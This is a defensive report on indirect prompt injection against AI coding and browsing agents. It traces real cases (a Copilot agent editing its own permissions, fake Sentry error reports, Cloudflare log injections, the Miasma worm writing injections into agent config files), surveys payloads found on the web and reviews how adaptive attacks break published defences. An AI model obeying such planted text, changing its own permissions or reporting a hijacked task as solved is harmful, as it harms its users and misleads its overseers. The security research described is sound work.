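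The step to look for in a trace is the agent's edit to its own permissions, even though the visible damage comes from the command. A defender can stop the attack at that step by preventing the agent from editing any file that controls its permissions. Protecting one setting isn't enough. Embrace The Red found that Copilot could also write to files that define automatic tasks or add new tool servers, and warned that an agent might change the settings of a different agent that uses the same folder.

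The finder reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025 and writes that the August updates fixed it. The official record, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and lists the affected versions as Visual Studio 2022 from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. It lists no version of VS Code, a separate product in which the finder demonstrated the attack, so someone who checks only the record could wrongly conclude that VS Code was never affected. The record also includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 13 August 2025, that lists no exploitation.

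The fix would still have been necessary with a more resistant model. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot in VS Code and could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the model he found most resistant.

### How much an attacker gains from several steps

A payload placed deep in a task may fail because the agent finishes before reaching it. Rashidi (2026) measured this in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, using an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Rashidi placed the payload in the result of one of the first five tool calls and ran 20 tasks for each position. Every task could be completed in three calls.

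| Tool result with the payload | Payload succeeded | Agent reached it but didn't obey | Agent never reached it | Success rate when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

Over all 20 tasks, the success rate fell from 60% for the first result to 20% for the second and zero for the fourth. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that the drop from first to second came almost entirely from runs that ended before reaching the second result. The agent may also resist later payloads more often, but seven or fewer runs reached each of them, which is too few to tell. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed at any position, partly because it used its tools less.

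Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result as a low-overhead defence, since this would have removed 12 of the 18 successes. That would work only against an attacker who can't influence the order of events. In the 0DIN demonstration, the program would not run until it was initialised, so the agent had to take the harmful step to complete the task. The error message leads the agent to the payload in most of the runs where it would otherwise never have reached it. In their README experiment, Kao and colleagues also found little loss in attack success when the payload was one or two links away.

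An attacker can also divide the payload itself. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, described nine ways in which prompt injections differ. They ask whether

- the system trusts the source
- the attack is split between several payloads
- the user can see the text
- a person could understand it
- it waits for a condition
- it changes the agent's memory or settings
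- it concerns the same topic as the user's request
- it changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content
- it lets the user's task finish

The second and fifth of these matter most for tracing. In a multi-payload attack, each text supplies a part that the others lack. In an example from Chang and colleagues, one web page led Devin, a coding agent, to start a server that shared its files on the local machine, and then sent it to a second page. The second page led Devin to open the server to the internet and reveal the address. A filter that judges each page separately could accept both, since a developer might want to share files locally or open a server to the internet.

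A conditional attack does nothing until a certain event occurs. In one attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein contained the injection. Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary was useful. When the user answered, whether yes or no, Copilot saved a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, where it affected later conversations. A tester who only asked for a summary would have found nothing wrong. A defender tracing the later damage would also miss the document unless they had logs of the earlier session.

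Such attacks are rare in benchmarks. Chang and colleagues paired their nine properties in every way, giving 144 combinations, and found that nine benchmarks together left 19 untested. The benchmarks missed 15 of the 36 combinations made up only of the less common types, such as hidden, conditional or multi-payload attacks.

They then had a model rewrite 40 AgentDojo attacks so that each was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added defence, had resisted all 40 originals, but 7 of the rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. They had picked Luna partly because it resisted all the originals, so the success rate could only go up. All three properties changed together, and the rewriting could also change the user's request, so we can't tell how much the condition contributed. None of the rewritten attacks was split between payloads.

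Neither study compares a multi-step attack with a single payload that has the same goal, so the advantage of splitting an attack into steps is still unmeasured.

### Tests that reached real companies

The demonstrations above took place in the researchers' own set-ups. In June 2026, the security company Tenet went further with an attack it calls agentjacking, described in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attack exploits Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website sends its reports using a key that anyone can read in the page's source code. Sentry intends the key to be public because it can only submit reports, but an outsider can use it to submit a false one.

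The false report includes what looks like advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks an agent to look into recent errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's connector, mistakes the advice for Sentry's own, and runs the attacker's package with the developer's permissions. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents did so even when instructed to ignore such content. The connector passes on text from strangers without marking it as such, so marking it would be an early way to stop the attack. Another would be to ask the user before the agent installs an unfamiliar package.

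Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. Someone could submit a false report to any of them, but many may not connect an agent to Sentry. Tenet also says that more than 100 agents acted on its reports in "controlled testing", with confirmed cases at companies as large as those in the Fortune 500. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* makes the stronger claim that these were assistants at more than 100 companies. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives a success rate of 85%. Even if that rate is accurate, multiplying it by 2,388 would not give the number of likely victims. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

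Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter, SC Media reports. According to CPO Magazine, Sentry said the root of the problem couldn't technically be fixed, and it was unclear whether criminals had used the method.

In August, Tenet extended the idea to other services. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack through Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the attacker's request but logs it, and the log entry carries the injection to an AI agent that reads it. The agent can then redirect the company's domain to the attacker and report the problem as solved. A trace of this attack has to include the firewall's log among the agent's inputs, even though the firewall blocked the request.

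### What attackers have been caught doing

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten injections that Forcepoint, another security company, found on live websites. One was meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, one to delete what appears to be a backup folder, and one to reveal a secret key. Others look more like jokes or self-promotion, such as a demand for a poem about corn and a request to credit the site's author. Most were hidden from visitors, for example in comments in the page's code.

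All ten texts were on public websites, but Sewani reports no agent that obeyed one and no victim. Each attack can be traced only to its first step, the text on the page, and we don't know whether an agent read it. Sewani takes similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying a well-known trick from each other would also produce similar wording. The texts show little tailoring to particular agents. Several address AI systems in general, and only one seems aimed at a particular company's models, using a string meant to make Anthropic's models refuse to answer.

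Forcepoint's search was more likely to find crude attacks, because it looked for stock phrases such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Google started in a similar way, then had Gemini classify the results and people check them. It drew on a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google acknowledges that its method could miss uncommon wording. The documentation in the 0DIN and AI Now demonstrations contains none of these stock phrases, so searches of this kind would miss it and can't show whether anyone is using such documentation against real targets.

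The Miasma campaign of June 2026 used a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and caused real damage. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* reports that the attackers started with a developer's stolen login details, which criminals had held for seven weeks, rather than with a document. Between 1 and 5 June, they compromised at least 89 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, in three waves that affected Red Hat and Microsoft Azure, among others. The malicious packages had valid certificates showing how they were built, so checking a package's origin would not have exposed them. Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories on 5 June.

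The worm targeted coding agents at a later stage. Tenable dates the files aimed at Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and VS Code to the third wave, on 5 June, although SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) says the worm was already attacking on two fronts on 3 June. Dataminr found that the worm's published source code targets 15 coding agents and writes prompt injections and hooks into their configuration files. Hooks are commands that a framework runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session.

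The framework runs a hook directly, so the hook doesn't need to deceive the model. Miasma is therefore good evidence that criminals use agents' configuration files to stay on a machine, but weaker evidence that prompt injection works for them. The published accounts don't separate the harm done by hooks from the harm done by prompt injection. In NVIDIA's demonstration with a malicious Go library, the attacker's code was also already running when it wrote the instruction file.

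Because of this order, a defender who finds a strange line in an instruction file should begin the trace with the program that wrote it, and also check what the agent did after reading it. The files can also travel further because they are part of the project. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* describes this type of worm spreading between an organisation's repositories through the developers' own tools. Dataminr warns that the files may keep collecting login details after a company has replaced the stolen ones. As well as removing the bad packages and changing the passwords, the clean-up therefore has to cover the agent configuration in every project that the infected machine could write to.

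## Testing a defence against injections that adapt

A control that would have stopped one traced attack may fail against the next, because the attacker can design the next one to get around it. A useful test therefore needs attacks designed to beat the defence being tested. Papers that propose defences have often left such attacks out, and the defences have performed much worse when others tested them this way.

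### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt optimised to block harmful requests.
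- **Training.** The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to screen text.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and rejects the input if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for tool calls that still occur.

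The researchers also used four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients calculated from the model's weights, the second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the third was a search in which a language model kept rewriting earlier payloads. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to do best.

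Seven of the defences can be added to different models in AgentDojo. The table gives the results for two models, in per cent. "Static" is a standard AgentDojo attack, "search" is the automated search with up to 800 attempts per scenario, and "useful work" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Search | Useful work | GPT-5 Mini: static | Search | Useful work |
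|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 | 0 | 69 | 75 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 | 0 | 81 | 42 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 | 0 | 49 | 54 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 | 0 | 75 | 77 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 | 0 | 56 | 61 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 | 0 | 71 | 66 |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded in every case tried against StruQ and Data Sentinel.

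Only eight of the twelve defences were tested on agents, all in AgentDojo and none on a coding agent. Of the other four, RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model, and StruQ and Data Sentinel were tested on text tasks without tools.

Static and adaptive results also differ partly because success was counted differently. The static attack was a single fixed text, while the adaptive search counted as a success if any one of up to 800 attempts worked. The search rarely used all 800. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence.

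Many readers will have seen these figures in Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, which reports them unreliably. They are better taken from the original paper by Nasr and colleagues. The review gives PIGuard an adaptive success rate of 89%, but the highest rate in the original is 71%. It also attributes results for TaskTracker and Instruction Detection to Nasr and colleagues, though neither is among the twelve defences they tested. Its figures for PromptGuard and Model Armor (91% and 78%) do match averages over the four models in the original. The review is also inconsistent about its own totals, with 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction. The abstract gives adaptive success as above 85%, although three of the six rates in the review's table are 85% or lower.

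### The order of a test

A defender can avoid most of these problems by testing in this order:

1. Fix the agent framework, model, versions, permissions and user requests.
2. Define harm by what the agent does, such as sending a planted secret to a server.
3. Measure how much ordinary work the agent completes without an attack, with and without the defence.
4. Run a fixed list of known attacks, again with and without the defence.
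5. Give an attacker the details of the defence and a stated budget, and let the attacker revise each attempt.
6. After every update, replay the saved attacks and run a new search.

A defence that fails at step 4 isn't ready for step 5, which costs far more. Passing step 4 means little by itself.

### Fixing the agent and the request

The record of a test should contain enough information for someone else to rebuild the agent. It should list the exact versions of the framework and model, the permission mode, the installed tools and skills, and the limits on network access. It should also include the user's request, which testers often treat as a minor detail.

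In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the request matters, using their benchmark CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 GitHub projects. It combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of skills and rules, and two ways of placing the payload, for a total of 1,920 runs.

The payload was ordinary malicious code in a build or test file. Running the code sent a system file to the attacker's server, so the attack could succeed without the agent obeying any written instruction. CIPR therefore measures how an agent handles untrusted code, which only partly overlaps with prompt injection.

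| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert | Task completed | Completed without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

With the payload in a test file, the attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. (The paper reports 4.5 times, but its own rates give 5.3.) An agent can often fix a bug without running the poisoned file. The installation task is harder to compare because its payload was in a build file.

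In the rules-file experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the user's request hardly mattered, probably because the editor loaded the rules regardless. A tester should vary the request most when it determines which files the agent opens or runs.

Wording had a much smaller effect than the task. Zhu and colleagues collected 635 real prompts from social media, sorted them into 15 styles and tried all 15 in a pilot. The main experiment used the three that differed most from neutral wording. The table compares the pilot differences, which Zhu and colleagues show in a chart, with the main results, in percentage points relative to neutral wording.

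| Style of request | Pilot | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Very short and indirect | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| Chatty and vague | −5.2 | −4.7 |
| Vague, with typing errors | +7.3 | +0.7 |

Effects usually shrink like this when researchers pick the most extreme results of a pilot. Only the very short style differed from neutral wording at the usual threshold (p = 0.036), and that difference wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

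The paper also gives two opposite explanations for the drop. Either a short request makes the agent explore more, so it discovers the poisoned file, or the agent does less and never reaches the payload. In one matched pair of runs, the agent made 37 tool calls after the short request and 52 after the neutral one. Overall, short requests also led to fewer alerts and fewer completed tasks, which favours the second explanation. The share of runs that were both safe and successful was 40.5% with short requests and 42.5% with neutral ones, so writing vaguer prompts does not work as a defence.

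### Counting harm, alerts and useful work

An agent can run a malicious file and then warn the user, or it can avoid harm without noticing anything because it never ran the file. Zhu and colleagues count attacks and alerts separately because a single score could hide either case.

An attack counts as successful only if the attacker's server receives the stolen data. An alert counts only if the agent identifies the suspicious content, so giving general security advice or avoiding the attack by chance doesn't qualify. GPT-4o judged from the transcripts whether the agent had raised an alert. In a sample of 192 transcripts, GPT-4o and the human reviewers each found 20 alerts, although GPT-4o had three false positives and three false negatives.

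In the bug-fixing tests, few attacks succeeded, but the agent raised an alert in only 1.3% of runs, so it mostly escaped harm by accident and would look careful to a tester who counted only attacks. Adding explicit security rules to ordinary skills raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate only went from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The alert rate alone would therefore overstate how well the rules work. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the alert often comes too late.

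A test of a defence should measure how much useful work the agent completes both without an attack and during one. In *DoomArena*, Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) placed malicious banner advertisements in front of a web-browsing agent running GPT-4o. The attack succeeded on 80.7% of tasks on a copy of Reddit. When they added a judge model that stopped the task if it detected an attack, the success rate fell to zero. That rate doesn't show how much useful work the agent still did under attack, because stopping a task also prevents the agent from finishing it.

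When there was no attack, the judge only reduced the share of completed tasks from 21.2% to 18.6%. But with the banners present, it reduced the share from 11.4% to zero, so anyone who could buy a banner could stop the agent from completing any tasks. That may be acceptable for an agent that makes payments, where an interrupted task does less harm than a theft, but the owner should know about it before choosing the defence.

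Some defences reduce an agent's useful work even when there is no attacker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard held the search's success rate to 71%, the lowest for that model, but it also cut useful work from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues point out that tuning the filters to raise fewer false alarms might remove even their small benefit.

### Static tests and the undefended agent

The static attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model. A vendor could have added any of these products to the model, run only the static attack and truthfully reported a success rate of zero.

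Running the same attacks on the undefended agent exposes this problem and also shows when a defence helps. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no protection, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a drop that large is unlikely to be sampling error. But the search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues believe more runs would raise its success rate against GPT-5 Mini. They didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of Spotlighting's benefit would remain.

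Static tests are still worth running because they take little effort, are easy to repeat after an update, and can catch an incorrectly installed defence. Filters that pass them may also stop careless attackers, who reuse old injections.

### What failed attempts can prove

The calculation applied earlier to *BrowseSafe++* has this general form, where p is the chance that each of n independent attempts succeeds:

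P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 100.

The same formula shows how little a clean test proves. If a tester sees no successes in 100 attempts, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

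which gives p ≈ 3%. For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation, so 300 clean attempts bring the limit down to about 1%.

If the true success rate is 3% per attempt, an attacker with 100 new attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that such an attacker has no more than a 5% chance, the tester would need to show that the true rate is below about 0.05%, which requires around 5,840 attempts without a success.

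All of this assumes that the attempts in the test resemble the ones the attacker will make. A hundred runs of one payload give a good estimate of that payload's success rate but almost no information about other payloads. For example, the static attack on PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in none of the scenarios. If the static test covered the same 80 scenarios as the search, the formula would put the true rate below 3.7%. That bound would apply only to the static attack, and the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

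An attacker who learns also breaks the assumption that p stays the same. Nasr and colleagues plotted the progress of their reinforcement-learning attacker against Data Sentinel. At first, every attempt failed. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A tester who stopped during the early failures would have seen no successful attacks and calculated a low upper limit on p, even though more training would soon have produced an attack that worked.

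The human competition shows the same difficulty. The success rate per submission against MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.0%, yet the paper reports that competitors beat every challenge, so the rate must have been rounded down. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard and only 9.3% succeeded without it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model weaker. Competitors earned more for shorter payloads, so anyone who found a working text had a reason to submit shortened versions of it. Success rates per submission therefore depend as much on the competitors' habits as on the defence. The share of scenarios that at least one person beat is a better measure, as long as the report also gives the number of people and attempts.

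### Giving the attacker room to change

*DoomArena* is mainly a framework for building tests, and its design makes it easy to exchange one attacker for another. The models in its experiments are old, so its success rates are mostly of historical interest. A tester specifies three things:

- the part of the environment that the attacker controls, such as a product catalogue or a web page
- the attack
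- the check that determines whether the attack succeeded

Software called the attack gateway wraps the environment and inserts the attacker's text as the agent works. The simplest attacker inserts a fixed string. A more capable one is a language model that reads the interaction so far and writes the next injection to suit it. Boisvert and colleagues can also give this model a description of the agent's tools and transcripts of earlier successes and failures. The task and the success check stay the same, so a tester can attribute any difference in results to the choice of attacker.

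The design also lets a tester combine sources of attack, which can greatly raise the success rate. On a copy of a shopping site, malicious banners succeeded on 40.6% of tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and malicious pop-ups on 42.7%. Together they succeeded on 97.4%, compared with the about 66% expected if the two had worked independently. GPT-4o showed no such effect, since pop-ups alone already succeeded on 92.7% of tasks.

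The attacker in a test should know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, and in 95% when they gave it MELON's paper and code. With these, it generated instructions for the agent to take the harmful action during the user's task and do something harmless during MELON's second run. Real attackers may not know which defence they face, but many defences are public, and a defence that works only while it is secret needs a separate argument that it will stay secret.

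The report should give the number of attempts, the attacker model, the feedback it received, the number of fresh starts and the amount of compute used. In these experiments the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would do better than a longer one, because results varied a lot between runs.

People should attack the defence too, if the budget allows. In the 29 scenarios that both the crowd and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the crowd, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A small company can't hire 500 attackers, but the developer of a defence can spend a few days trying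 to break it, and usually knows where to start.

An automated attacker can raise its score without exposing a real weakness in the defence. Against StruQ, one learned to do this by repeating a string many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. A tester should also rerun each successful payload several times.

A defence must be tested on tasks where an attack could succeed. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack couldn't have succeeded in most of their scenarios. They recommend testing these defences on tasks where the agent's next action depends on what it reads. Installing a project from its README is one such task.

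### Repeating the test after an update

After an update to the model, the framework or the defence, the tester can replay the saved payloads to quickly check whether an old weakness has returned. Any new search for attacks should use the same budget as the last one, or the two results won't be comparable. If the attacker model has also improved, the tester can run both the old and the new attacker once to distinguish a weaker defence from a stronger attack.

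Published results also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Code 2.1.12, which was released before the default permission mode changed, so their results are evidence about the older product.

### Signs of a weak test

A reader who has only the published report can still check for these problems:

- **The attacks are all old.** A fixed list from an earlier paper measures resistance to that list. The developers may even have trained the defence on it.
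- **The test covers one framework or one model.** In CIPR, without added skills or rules, the attack succeeded in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex and in 7.7% with the same model in OpenCode.
- **The report gives no figure for useful work, or an implausible one.** CIPR's Claude Code runs without added skills had an attack success rate of 6.6%, but the agent completed none of its 610 tasks. Either the agent or the check for completed tasks was probably broken, so the low attack rate is weak evidence of resistance. The paper also gives two task success rates for the same group of Codex runs, 64.3% and 36.8%, so the completion figures in the table above are uncertain too.
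- **Refusals and crashes are in the same total.** In another set of Claude Code runs, 160 of 484 ended in infrastructure errors. Zhu and colleagues excluded these and reported a 9.0% attack success rate. Counting the crashes as failed attacks would have lowered it to 6.0% without making the agent any safer.
- **There is no undefended comparison.** The zeros for GPT-5 Mini would look like excellent results for all seven defences.
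- **The testers set up the defence badly.** Boisvert and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a safety filter, missed most attacks. They had set it to respond to only one of its 14 categories of unsafe content, so the result says little about what the filter could do with other settings.

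## Choosing defences that act on what the agent reads

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke act on the agent's input. They mark untrusted text, screen it, or train the model to resist it. Newer defences use the same approaches, and one has a second model rewrite the text before the agent reads it.

### Random separators

A developer can put untrusted text between two markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the markers never change, an attacker who learns them can write the closing marker into the text, and whatever follows will seem to come from the developer. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), the defence proposed in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, uses different markers for each request. The program

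1. picks a pair of separators at random from a list
2. puts the untrusted text between them
3. picks a template for the system prompt and writes the chosen separators into it
4. joins the system prompt to the wrapped text and sends both to the model

To build the list, the researchers tested 100 separators against strong attacks, kept the best 20, and had a language model write variations on them over several rounds. This produced 84 separators, each of which failed against at most 10% of the test attacks. Long rows of ordinary keyboard symbols with labels such as BEGIN did best, and emoji did badly.

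Suppose an attacker knows the whole list of n separators and guesses one. The guess is right with probability 1/n, and the paper assumes that a right guess always succeeds. If the guess is wrong, the attack still succeeds with some average probability q. The overall chance is

P(success) = 1/n + (n − 1)/n × q

With 100 separators and q = 5%, this gives 1% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95%. The paper's other example, with 1,000 separators and q = 1%, gives about 1.1%. Most of the improvement comes from the lower q rather than the longer list. With 1,000 separators and q still at 5%, the chance is 5.1%, and an endless list would only bring it down to 5%.

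So once the list is reasonably long, nearly all the remaining risk is q, the chance that the text works without breaking the separator. Separators mark where a stranger's text begins and ends, but they can't make it less convincing. In the 0DIN demonstration, the agent would have had a good reason to follow the setup notes and the error message even if perfect separators had enclosed them, because the developer had asked it to get the project running. An agent that ignored every instruction between the separators would have been safe, but it couldn't have installed the project.

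In the main test, the researchers ran 1,200 attacks five times each on four models. The attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33% of the time on Llama. The agent only summarised text supplied by its user, and the attacks were fixed in advance. The paper gives no rates for the same models without PPA, so we can't tell how much of the resistance came from it.

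The wording around the separators also made a large difference. In an earlier test on GPT-3.5, the success rate ranged from 21% to 95% across five templates, and the researchers used the best one in the main test. PPA is designed to vary the template as well as the separators, but choosing at random from templates that differ this much would probably weaken the defence more than it helped.

### Separators made fresh for each request

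The PPA list is public, and a separator that leaks in one reply may come up again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* replaces the list with a new pair for each request, which the program computes by hashing the time, a session identifier and a random number. Each separator contains 96 bits of the result, so the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 2^96. This makes the 1/n term in the formula negligible, but q remains.

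Fresh separators stopped more attacks than the old list in several tests. On Llama 3.3 70B, a payload that combined odd spelling with a claim of urgency succeeded 88 times out of 100 with the old list and 38 times with fresh separators. Successes for a payload split into parts fell from 26 out of 30 to 4. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, successes for the urgent payload fell from 45 to 38 out of 100, which could be chance.

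The paper attributes the result to the unpredictable boundaries, but this is doubtful. The payloads were fixed texts whose methods don't depend on guessing a separator, and no separator leaked in these runs. Unlike the old separators, the fresh ones are also all long, labelled and built to one pattern, and that format may have worked better on the model. A test with one unchanging separator in the new format would have shown whether unpredictability mattered.

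When a payload asked the model to repeat its separators, the model did so every time in both versions. Using new separators for each request limits the damage, because a leaked pair is useless in the next one. The method needs no training and adds almost no delay, so developers lose little by using it, as long as they don't rely on it to stop persuasive text.

### Trust labels

A separator marks text as untrusted, while a trust label can also record where the text came from, such as the user, the project's owner or an unknown website. OpenHands added a simple label to its system prompt, in the form of a warning about project text. The framework has to set the label according to how the text arrived, because an attacker can forge any statement of origin within the text.

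Skills are hard to label because, as Li and colleagues point out, the Agent Skills format defines no boundary between instructions and data. The framework also puts every installed skill's description into the system prompt, so a label based on position would give a stranger's description the same standing as the developer's instructions.

Even a correct label can fail if the model doesn't apply it to the whole message. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) attacked an email assistant with messages that quoted an earlier email in which the user supposedly gave it permission to reply. The attacker wrote the whole message, including the quotation. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised a plain claim of permission as the sender's assertion, but treated the same claim as the user's own words when it appeared inside a forged quotation. An accurate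 label on the message would have helped only if the model also applied it to the quotation. The study didn't test explicit labels, so it is unclear how much they would have helped.

### Training against an attacker that also learns

A model trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker and a defender against each other, both starting from the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject text several times during one task. Before each injection, it receives the defender's actions so far and the results of its own earlier attempts.

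The training has three stages. The attacker first learns from successful attacks written by two stronger models, because an attacker that never succeeds gets almost no feedback to learn from. Both models then improve by reinforcement learning. The attacker gets 1 point for a successful attack and at most 0.05 for a failed one. The defender's score depends on both safety and useful work:

| Outcome | Defender's score |
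|---|---|
| Attack failed, task completed | 1.0 |
| Attack failed, task not completed | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeded | −1.0 |

A defender that refuses everything loses points under this scheme. Each side also plays against saved earlier versions of the other, so that the defender stays resistant to old attacks while learning to handle new ones.

In the last stage, the researchers run the saved attackers against two much stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They keep the runs in which the stronger model finished the task safely and fine-tune the defender on them, along with some successful runs in which no injection was triggered. The table shows results in per cent, averaged over three rounds of testing, each with 1,187 adaptive attack cases and 157 clean tasks.

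| Defender | Attack succeeded | Task completed safely under attack | Task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 39.6 | 77.9 |
| Trained only on fixed attacks | 31.0 | 46.7 | 75.6 |
| After the attacker and defender trained together | 25.8 | 54.8 | 79.2 |
| After the final stage | 0.2 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

The final stage accounts for most of the improvement, but it depends on the earlier training. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the joint training and fine-tuned the original model on examples made with fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 15.0%. Using examples made with the trained attackers instead reduced it to 6.0%, and also starting from the jointly trained defender reduced it to about 0.2%.

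The defender also did better against attacks from outside its training. The success rate fell from 31.8% to 2.5% on AgentDyn's own injections, and from 22.7% to 2.0% on the harder version of InjecAgent. In the most demanding outside test, AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 wrote adaptive attacks, and the rate fell from 37.4% to 14.1%. It was already 15.8% before the final stage, so the stage that nearly eliminated successes by the familiar kind of attacker made little difference against an unfamiliar one. The 14.1% rate is therefore the more useful figure for anyone who expects unfamiliar attackers.

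Extra attempts also helped the attacker. When four saved attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases, compared with 0.25% for a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it, and the success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is the right kind of test, but the attacker had the same base model as the defender and had been trained alongside it.

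CoER does little harm to useful work on average. Completion of clean tasks rose slightly, although with 157 tasks the rise could be due to chance. On AgentDyn's own injections, the final stage reduced the safe completion of travel tasks by 15 points without making them any safer. The larger drawback is that the training requires access to the model's weights and two strong teachers. One of those teachers, GLM-5.2, had an attack success rate of 0.4% on the same adaptive cases without this training. CoER is therefore most attractive to a developer who needs a small model. Nobody has tried it on a coding agent that follows a README.

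### What the laboratories report

The large developers train their models against injection too, and their published results have improved quickly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 5. The test, from the security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

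| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
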